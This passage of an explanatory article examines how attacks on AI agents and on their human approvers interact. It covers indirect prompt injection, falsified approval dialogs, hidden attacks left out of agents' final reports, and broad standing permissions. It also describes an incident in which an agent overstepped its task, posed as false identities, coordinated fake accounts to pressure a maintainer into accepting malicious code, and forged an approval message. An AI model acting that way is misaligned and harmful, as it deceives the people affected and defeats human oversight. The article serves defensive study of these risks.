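# Defending systems in which AI agents and people share decisions

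## What are the two attack surfaces, and where do they meet?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools such as email, a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Companies use agents to answer correspondence, write software and prepare payments. Because a wrong step can cost money or destroy files, many designs require a human approver to accept or reject the agent's riskier actions. An attacker can therefore target either the model, which may follow instructions in text it should only have read, or the approver, who may believe a false account of what the agent is about to do.

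### How an agent works

The user usually states a goal without specifying the steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that gathers information, selects tools and revises its plan as results arrive. In practice, the agent runs in a loop. The model reads its input text, chooses a next step and writes a tool call, which is a request, with arguments, to a program outside the model. That program runs, and the software around the model adds the result to the text the model reads on the next turn.

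*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses the example of an office assistant with three tools, one for reading emails, one for sending messages and one for calendar events. To send a message, the model writes the name of the tool, the recipient and the text, and ordinary software does the sending. The agent can affect the world only through such calls, so they are a natural place for a check. Many calls only fetch information, but others are consequential actions, which change something outside the agent, for example by making a payment, deleting data or sending a message. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat makes a similar distinction, running read-only calls by itself and asking the user to approve the rest.

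A company might use an AI assistant to read supplier emails and propose payments, which a finance officer approves. An email arrives that appears to come from a supplier the company has paid for years. After reading it, the assistant proposes paying the latest invoice into a different bank account and describes the change as routine. The supplier's name, invoice number and amount are all correct. Only the account is wrong, and the assistant's note gives the officer no reason to check it.

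### Why planted text works on a model

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. Researchers call it "indirect" when it arrives through outside content, as it does in the payment case. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The developers tell a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to pass the candidate. The model receives the developers' instruction and the CV as one text, and it may act on both.

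SQL injection is a similar flaw in web applications, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is the command so that the database never executes the rest. David C argues that language models provide no basis for a similar fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and it does this in the same way whether the text is a command or quoted material.

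Developers try to mark the difference by labeling each piece of text with its source, such as the user or a tool, and training the model to give tool output less authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and warnings as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to find out why. They trained simple classifiers to identify, from that activity, which source a model was attributing a passage to. The training text was identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with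 correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was relabelled as the user's words. The model's attribution therefore depended on the wording and hardly at all on the label. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The gardening test used a single open model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others.

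Planted text doesn't always look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or talking people into things. Filters that scan incoming text do badly against these attacks because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In the payment case, the new account number is data, so a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still accept a false one. The assistant lacks a rule about what an email may settle. As Zhou and Zhang put it, outside content can inform a decision without having any authority to approve it. For example, a supplier's email may tell the assistant which invoice is due, but it should not be enough to redirect the money.

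### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. No one had broken in; Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own and the user's, which it could not keep apart.

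A confused deputy is a trusted program with real privileges that someone tricks into using them for the wrong party. The payment assistant closely fits this description because it proposes payments with the company's permission but takes the account number from whoever wrote the email.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users could then pass on only the authority they already had. David C doubts that language models can be fixed so completely and calls them "inherently confusable". He advises lowering the risk and limiting the harm, and considering not using a model if the remaining risk is too high. Excess authority is a hazard even without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a trial of an assistant built to file access requests. When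 a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent owner, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

### The person as a surface

Designers add an approver partly to catch a confused deputy, but the approver is also a deputy and holds the most important privilege. In the payment case, the assistant can only propose a payment and the finance officer releases the money, so the attacker has to steer both of them.

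People can be deceived by an approval request (the message or screen on which the approver decides) that describes a harmful action as harmless. They can be hurried, as when a payment is due within the hour and nobody rings the supplier to check it. They can also be worn down by the number of requests. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, which under a strict policy produces ten separate requests for approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype built at Microsoft in which one user can run several agent tasks at once, and identifies people's capacity to oversee all these agents as the main limit on the approach.

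Invoice fraud already works on finance officers without any AI, when fraudsters send them false bank details directly. If an agent handles the email, the officer reads a tidy summary from the company's own software instead, and doesn't see anything odd about the email's sender or tone.

Researchers have shown this with real coding agents. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes three agents reviewing a proposed change to a software project. All three asked the user before running any shell command, as their default settings require. By then, however, planted text had misled the models about the results of their earlier checks. The reasoning shown to the user rested on that error and made a malicious change look safe to merge. A developer who inspected the change outside the agent could have caught it, but the paper notes that this defeats the purpose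 of handing the review to an agent.

### The handoffs, in order

The two surfaces meet at the handoffs, where the model's output becomes the person's input or vice versa. A single task can contain six kinds of handoff. Magentic-UI implements most of them, and Kolluri and colleagues describe another, endorsement, in which a person decides to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted.

| Handoff | Who produces the information | Who relies on it | In the payment case |
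|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user | The agent | The officer asks the assistant to settle this week's invoices |
| Approval of a plan | The agent, which drafts the steps | The user, who accepts or edits them | Read new invoices, match them to orders, propose payments |
| Approval of an action | The agent, which supplies the tool call and often a reason | The approver | The officer sees payee, amount, account and a note that the change is routine |
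| Endorsement of data | An outside party, whose text the agent passes on | The person who vouches for it, then the agent | The officer accepts the supplier's email as genuine |
| The final report | The agent | The user | The assistant reports that it has settled every invoice |
| Escalation after a block | The control that stopped the action, along with the agent | The approver | A rule stops a payment to an unknown account and the officer must decide |

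The user's request is the only handoff that goes purely from person to agent. At every later handoff, the person relies at least partly on something the agent wrote or chose to show.

The plan is less exposed than it may seem, because in Magentic-UI the user accepts it before the agent acts, so the agent has not yet opened the attacker's email. But the plan can settle little at that stage. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, because the agent discovers resources along the way. The officer can be right to approve "propose payments" without knowing anything about the account number that turns up later.

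The assistant has already read the email by the time it asks the person to approve the payment or endorse the email. Each endorsement decision carries higher stakes. For the ten-item list, one endorsement of the email replaces ten approvals, which saves the person a lot of effort if the email is honest. If it isn't, one mistaken endorsement covers everything that follows from it. Systems that offer endorsement rely on trust labels, which record where each piece of data came from.

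Escalation differs because the approver gets at least one piece of information that the model did not write. In the design of Kolluri and colleagues, the system blocks any tool call that does not satisfy a written policy, and a blocked call can go to a person, who then knows that it failed the policy check. Information the model did not write can also help a person check the final report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes how users of Magentic-UI can check a summary of the plan, a trace that describes each action, and the final answer. All three are accounts of the work in words, but each action in the trace also links to a screenshot of the page as it was at the time.

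### What the attacker controls

The attacker in the payment case can write an email, a web page or a document that the agent will read, but can do nothing else directly. Kolluri and colleagues assume, as is common in this line of research, that the user, the model that plans and the tools are all trustworthy, while the data sources may contain planted instructions. Trusting the user here means assuming that the finance officer is honest, not that the officer will recognize a false request.

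Stronger attackers can supply the tools an agent uses, which breaks an assumption behind many defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on an Ox Security study of 542,207 open-source components, in which 22% of the suspicious tool servers for agents contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. Weaker attackers still deserve the attention they get, because almost anyone can be one. Sending an email costs nothing, and agents increasingly read email. In a Menlo consumer survey cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% had given an agent access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

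### How common planted instructions are

Google searched the public web for prompt injections in a study that SC Media dates to April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The researchers matched known phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. A naive search returned mostly articles about prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks, notes to guide AI summaries, attempts to get one business recommended over others, and text meant to drive AI crawlers away. A small number were meant to steal data and some to delete the reader's files, mostly with little skill. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

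The trade press has repeated that last figure widely, but it is hard to interpret because Google published no count with it, and a one-third rise from a very small base would still leave very few cases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives counts, based on 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of the same archive. It reports 12,075 confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two further sources raised the total to 15,387, of which only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions. Thousands came from site owners trying to protect their content or unmask bots. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, so a person who opened the page to check it would not have seen them.

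Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models follow instructions planted in web pages. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% at worst, for smaller models reading plain text, and stayed between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. However, the task was to summarise a page, and most of the planted instructions were crude and written for any machine that might read them. These rates may not hold for an email written to target one company's payment assistant.

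There have since been signs of more purposeful activity. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. Another firm, Forcepoint, found the same templates on several domains and took this as a hint of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. That inference looks weak to me, because 54 templates account for 95% of all cases in the data of Khodayari and colleagues, and those cases include pranks and copyright notices.

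None of these counts covers email, the channel used in the payment case. Common Crawl holds public pages and leaves out inboxes and most social media. Email attacks do work on deployed products. TechRadar reports that researchers at Salt Labs emailed an account connected to Manus, a commercial agent, which ran code hidden in the message and warned the owner only afterwards. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

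## How does an attack on the model reach the person, and the reverse?

The owner of the Manus account heard about the hidden code from the agent that had just run it. People who work with agents often learn what an agent did from the agent itself. The agent writes the summary of what it found, the reason for what it proposes and often the approval request, so anyone who can influence what the model reads can also influence what the approver reads. Someone who influences the person can also influence the agent, because the agent acts on the text the person pastes, the documents they endorse and the permissions they save.

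### What the approver reads

In the payment case, the supplier's email enters the model's input alongside the company's own order records, and the model writes that the change of account is routine. The officer reads this and approves the change, although the attacker has never contacted the officer.

The misleading sentence can arise in two ways. If the email contains only a false account number, the assistant repeats a claim it did not check. If the email contains instructions, the assistant may follow them, which makes it a compromised agent and lets the attacker influence the explanation as well as the payment. The officer sees much the same screen either way. Asking the assistant for more detail may not help, because the answer draws on the same email.

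The account number on the screen deserves more trust than the explanation if the software copies it straight from the tool call. The officer can then see where the money will go, even though the attacker chose the destination. The explanation is free text and need not match the call. An officer who always compares the account number with the supplier's file will catch the fraud regardless of the explanation, but one who uses the explanation to decide whether to check the number probably won't.

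A person who approves an agent's action relies on the screen to show that action faithfully. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Checkmarx showed that attackers could make approval dialogs in two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, look harmless when approving them would run malicious code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, Anthropic acknowledged the reports in August 2025 and classed them as informational. Microsoft acknowledged one in October 2025 and later closed it without a fix, saying the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

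There is a case for this view, since the attacker must already have reached the model and the person still has to click to approve. But OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, recommends human approval as a mitigation for prompt injection. If a successful injection can also falsify the approval dialog, the mitigation fails in the situation it is meant for.

### What the final report leaves out

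The user reviews only the actions for which the system pauses for approval. For everything else, the user mostly relies on the agent's final report. Suppose the payment assistant, following instructions in the email, also changes the bank details in the company's supplier file, and the system allows this without approval. The assistant then reports that it has settled every invoice but leaves out the change to the file. Next month's payment will go to the new account, even without another suspicious email.

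Most tests of prompt injection count an attack as successful if the agent carries out the planted task. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, also recorded whether the user could have noticed the attack from the agent's final reply. They counted a successful attack as open if the reply mentioned, for example, an unfamiliar account number or an action the user hadn't requested, and as hidden otherwise. They used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and ran 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task on each of four models.

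With no defence, the strongest attack from earlier work succeeded in 20% to 42% of pairings, depending on the model. Between 50% and 83% of those successes were hidden. The table shows results for a new attack that Lee and colleagues designed to stay hidden, both with no defence and with Task Shield, which blocks any tool call that doesn't appear to serve the user's task.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful and hidden, no defence | Successful attacks, Task Shield | Successful and hidden, Task Shield |
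|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% | 17.9% |

Task Shield stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on each of the four models, but a larger share of those that got through were hidden. That share, calculated by dividing the hidden rate by the success rate, was 47% to 80% without Task Shield and 74% to 96% with it. It rose for all four models, though some of the counts are small (only 38 attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past Task Shield).

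In the banking tasks, between 26% and 64% of the successful attacks were hidden from the user, a lower share than in most other tasks. Lee and colleagues think this is because banking actions often produce a confirmation, which the model may pass on to the user. In one case where it didn't, the user asked for their total spending in March 2022, and the agent read the transactions, sent money to the attacker's account and replied with a total of $1,050.

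A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the replies into open and hidden. Two people checked its work by labelling 500 of them and found 201 hidden, which agrees well with GPT-4o's 198. The sample took 100 successes from each of five attacks, so the 40% hidden in it is not an estimate of the share of real attacks that stay hidden. The people's count ranged from 13 in 100 for one attack to 73 in 100 for another.

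These figures probably understate how many attacks a user would miss when reading the reply. The people and the model that sorted the replies knew what the attacker wanted, whereas a busy user may overlook an extra account number. Researchers have separately tested how often users notice a compromised agent at work. However, a wrong answer could also alert the user. Under the new attack, Qwen3 completed only 35% of the users' tasks correctly, down from 90% with no attack. The tests also stopped after one exchange, and a user might discover the damage later, although by then a payment may be hard to recover. All four models are fairly old, and newer ones may fall for such attacks less often.

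### How this differs from phishing

In phishing, a fraudster writes to the victim posing as someone the victim trusts. The victim can check whether they know the sender, whether the address is right and whether they were expecting the message. These checks don't help the finance officer much, because the request comes from an assistant the company chose, on the usual screen, in answer to a task the officer set that morning, and it cites a real invoice.

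Rejecting the assistant's request is also more trouble than deleting a phishing email. Deleting the email takes a second and doesn't affect the day's work, but if the officer rejects the request, one of their own invoices stays unpaid and they have to find out why.

The defender has some advantages, though. Unlike a fraudster's email, the approval screen is under the company's control, so the company can redesign it and have ordinary software, rather than the model, write the important parts. The attacker also has to get past the model first, and normally can't answer if the officer raises a doubt, although a capable agent could answer on the attacker's behalf.

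### An agent that argued with its reviewer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate a person with no attacker directing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one of them, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

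SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) gives more details from a Reuters report. The agent had mistakenly linked the developer to the exercise because it had seen the domain of the developer's email address in records inside the test network. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent then altered the code and argued with him, and a second account joined in to defend the first.

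The second account claimed to have reviewed the code independently. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the model's summarised reasoning shows that the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account, so that the two would not look coordinated. Demir told Reuters that he had no idea he was arguing with an agent and that he began to doubt himself after both accounts replied. He settled the matter by running the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. The maintainer then confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the request.

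AISI's summary credits a maintainer with catching the code and mentions a member of the public who tested it. SC Media reports that Demir raised the alarm. The case does not show that human approval works on its own, because the approver had help from a stranger.

No one had planted instructions in the agent. AISI attributes its actions to persistence in its assigned task and states that it "was never instructed to deceive". By the definition above, it was not a compromised agent. The case still shows how an agent can respond when a reviewer objects, and an attacker who took control of a similar agent might be able to use the same ability.

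The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its intended scope. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

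The maintainer was also better placed than the finance officer, because the code came from a stranger and the discussion was public, so a bystander could test the code and object. AISI still judged that the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Tony Garcia, security chief at the financial infrastructure company Infineo, is less confident about large organisations. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, he suggests that an unfamiliar name may be enough there to get something approved without scrutiny.

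AISI's researchers later examined how the agent had justified its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

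Yet as the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 increasingly gave the right answer when the researchers asked it directly, saying that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they gave such an answer. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. Still, people who question an agent to make approval safer may learn little about what it will do next, even from a sensible answer.

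The agent's reasons were unreliable too. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. As Järviniemi and colleagues note, a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. An approver in a hurry could easily accept such an argument. Because the agent can make this kind of mistake on its own, a false explanation on an approval screen doesn't prove that an attacker wrote it.

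### From the person back to the model

The agent in the AISI case also left a fake automated message to tell the next AI agent that the malicious change had been approved and was waiting to go in. The message appears in the diagram that Willison reproduces. A forged approval is useful to an attacker because other agents may act on it, but a real approval that a person gave based on false information is even more useful.

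The simplest example is pasted text, which reaches the model as the officer's own words. If the officer pastes in the supplier's email and adds "please deal with this", the attacker's sentences arrive with the officer's authority. A trust label may not help, because the text did come from the user, and the officer's honesty is no evidence that the copied email is safe. Uploading a file can be worse, since the model may receive pages that the officer never opened.

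Endorsing a document has a wider effect, since one endorsement can replace many later approvals. The officer vouches only for the part they read, but the agent uses the whole document. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages were invisible in a browser, so a person could read every visible word of one of those pages and endorse it without seeing the instructions.

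If an officer who approves payments relies on an AI assistant's summary of a malicious email instead of reading the email, the attack can pass from the model to the person and back within a few minutes. The email shapes the summary, the officer believes the summary and endorses the payment, and that endorsement removes the check that would have stopped it.

### Permissions that outlast their reason

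A standing permission is an approval that a person gives once and that covers later actions of the same kind. The finance officer might decide that payments to a longtime supplier no longer need approval. Months later, an attacker emails a new account number for that supplier. If the permission depends only on the supplier's name, the payment goes through without a request to the officer, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive the officer. If it also depends on the account number, the permission doesn't cover the new account and the officer gets a request.

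Programmers often grant permissions like this. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requests approval before running many commands unless the user has set it not to. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without approval. About 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In 25% of interactive sessions, permission checks were off from the start. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

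Many of the rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with a rule had one that let the agent run almost anything. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

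A developer who is tired of approving the same test twenty times a day might write a rule that lets the agent run Python without asking. Later the agent reads a web page with planted instructions and uses Python to run the attacker's program. The software allows the command because the rule doesn't distinguish tests from other Python programs, even though the developer had only tests in mind.

Anthropic published these figures while arguing for a product change that replaces most approval requests with an action classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action. It therefore had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The figures also count settings rather than attacks. A developer who turns off the checks inside a well-built sandbox takes a much smaller risk than one who does so on a laptop that holds company passwords, and the percentages do not distinguish between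 the two. These caveats do little to weaken the finding about broad rules, because a rule that permits any command gives no protection wherever it applies.

People write such rules partly because they get so many requests. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto adopted the classifier because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Garcia told TechTarget that he considers overwhelmed reviewers a bigger threat than manipulated ones, and his team's agents can produce dozens of code changes a day for people to approve. The settings data partly support him. But the two problems are connected, because when a reviewer writes a broad rule to escape the workload, a future attacker no longer needs to manipulate anyone.

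Anthropic's classifier mode deals with part of this. While it is on, the software ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so the commands they would have allowed go to the classifier. Narrower rules still apply before the classifier does. The broad rules stay in the settings file and take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

A compromised agent could also get a standing permission by sending the user a misleading request that they answer with "don't ask again". A new session would clear the attacker's text from the model's input, but the saved permission would remain the next time planted text got through.

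## How often do people notice that something is wrong?

A misleading request for a standing permission succeeds only if the user doesn't notice anything wrong with it. Four experiments give some idea of how often people notice, although the problems they could have noticed differed a good deal between experiments. The largest experiment is the only one that measured a catch rate for approval requests, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer blocks.

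### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage.

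The testers caught and blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With a sample this large, chance would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, so any large error would come from how Anthropic set up the test.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people stop paying attention to something that keeps appearing without consequence. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap, and perhaps only some testers reached 50 prompts. If the people who clicked fastest saw the most prompts, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather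 than the effect of repetition.

Anthropic also published figures from ordinary use of Claude Code, where people approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't show how carefully people review prompts, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

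Users reject 3% of all prompts, and testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous ones, so people do seem to distinguish dangerous prompts from others to some extent. After 50 prompts, however, testers were hardly more likely to block a dangerous command than ordinary users are to block commands in general. The comparison is rough because the testers and the users are different people.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them. They often do so because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they notice danger. It does suggest that they read plans much more closely than permission prompts. This is a problem for security because an attacker has usually had the least chance to interfere when the agent presents its plan.

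### Which way the limits push

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the classifier, but this could hardly have distorted its count of approvals, because the count is simple. The choice of commands matters, though, because Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a "clearly dangerous" command is likely to be one of these. This probably raised the classifier's score more than it lowered the testers' score. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks) for either the classifier or the testers.

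The testers worked in someone else's test environment, with none of their own files at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing would happen if they approved a bad command. This probably lowered the catch rate, perhaps by a lot. Knowing they were being evaluated may have raised it a little, although testers who expected to be graded on their code might have hurried through the prompts to get back to coding.

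The command's obvious danger almost certainly raised the detection rate. An attacker who controls an agent would choose a command that looks routine over one that looks destructive if both did the same job, and the agent could give a plausible reason for it, as in the payment case. People who miss seven out of eight obvious dangers are unlikely to do better with a disguised one, unless they care much more about the outcome or habitually check the detail that is wrong.

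### Working with a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested disguised attacks. They built HAT-Lab, a platform on which people do realistic work with an agent that the researchers have compromised. The 303 participants each completed three of nine tasks. In one, the user had to choose the best job candidate, and a hidden note in one CV told the agent to favour that applicant. In another, the agent handled the user's email, sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the messages that showed it had done so. In a third, an AI travel agent added ten dollars to one ride company's price so that a competitor looked cheaper. Nine in ten participants had a degree and half used AI every day, so they seemed well placed to notice the attacks.

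Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They then asked for a description, to see whether the person had understood the attack. Participants did not have to approve or reject anything.

Each participant received one of three warnings. The mildest was a single notice at the start. A stronger one put an icon and a reminder beside every reply, and the strongest was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output and stayed until the user acknowledged it. The share of participants who noticed something wrong rose from 8.6% with the notice to 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. Fewer identified the problem correctly, 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. The notice had little chance of working because only 24% of the people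 who got it were aware of it.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task where the agent made up its citations, the share of users who noticed rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. In a cover letter task, where the sign of tampering was an odd foreign spelling, it rose from 6.3% to 40%. For the inflated fare and the leaked emails, it rose from 7.9% and 9.3% respectively to only 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A user can see a strange word at a glance, but has to look up a fare somewhere else or work out what happened in a mailbox. These percentages come from small groups, probably about 20 people for each task with the alert.

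Many people who missed the attack trusted AI systems more afterwards, particularly if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who got the alert, those who missed every attack rated their enjoyment of the session at 4.59 out of 5, against 3.96 for those who noticed one. The people who missed the attacks seem to have taken the warnings as proof that the system was protecting them. If so, a warning that doesn't make someone check may leave them less careful the next time.

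### How far to trust the HAT-Lab figures

The paper's description of its method gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables of results use 183, 60 and 60. Only the unequal groups fit the overall noticing rate of 14.1% that Li and colleagues report, since the balanced ones would give 17.8%. The figures for the two stronger warnings are therefore probably based on 60 people each. Li and colleagues don't explain how random assignment could have produced such uneven groups. If the assignment wasn't random, the groups may have differed in other ways.

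The percentages also appear to be shares of tasks, not people. Another table in the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, which makes sense if each person had three chances to notice one. Quoting the study as showing that 8.6% of people notice a compromised agent therefore probably understates how many eventually notice something.

A more serious weakness is the lack of an attack-free control. All nine tasks contained an attack, and the paper describes no group that worked with an honest agent. Some people would have answered "unsure" about ordinary output, and there is no way to subtract them from the number who noticed something wrong. The problem is worst for the alert, because a person who has just read that some output is suspicious can repeat that when a researcher asks whether anything seemed unusual.

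Correct identification is a safer measure, since people rarely guess the right explanation. Correct identification also rose with the alert, so the alert probably did help. It would help less in a real product, where most alerts would be false alarms and users would learn to dismiss them. HAT-Lab's participants had little opportunity to learn to dismiss alerts.

Technical skill didn't help people notice attacks. With the one-time notice, IT professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and other participants noticed 9.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. None of the professionals noticed when the agent recommended a malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues argue that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces but take for granted the process behind it. People who felt sure they could spot problems with AI noticed about as few attacks as people who didn't.

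### Errors that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, included for comparison. In two others it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and in the remaining two it had a visible defect that made the checks fail. The researchers warned all the programmers in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

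Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the task. Nine of 12 people caught billing code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 caught scheduling code that merged two classes when one began as the other ended. Dissanayake and colleagues report no rate for visible defects and state only that participants readily identified them. A rate would mean little, because a comment beside the failed check pointed out the problem and nobody could move on until the checks passed.

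The experiment is most useful for showing where people went wrong. Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so few were simply careless. But they looked into a risk that mattered for the task in only 40 cases. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, understood that evidence in 30 and fixed the defect in 26 (two more defects were fixed in other ways).

The biggest loss came from checking the wrong thing. Some participants reran the example that came with the task, and others told the agent to check its own code, but neither check would reliably expose the billing error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. The finance officer could make the same mistake by confirming the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, and then approving the payment in the belief that it had been properly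 checked.

People who missed a silent defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 cases where one got through, the participant rated their confidence that the work met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Skill helped here, unlike in HAT-Lab. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Skill may have helped because the fault was in the code itself, where a good programmer can find it by reading. In several HAT-Lab tasks, the fault was in a document the agent had read, and knowing the subject well gives a person no particular reason to suspect the document.

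These were ordinary bugs that nobody was trying to hide. An attacker who knew which checks a company relies on could choose a change that passes all of them, so 39% is probably too high an estimate for deliberate sabotage of similar difficulty.

### How developers decide what to check

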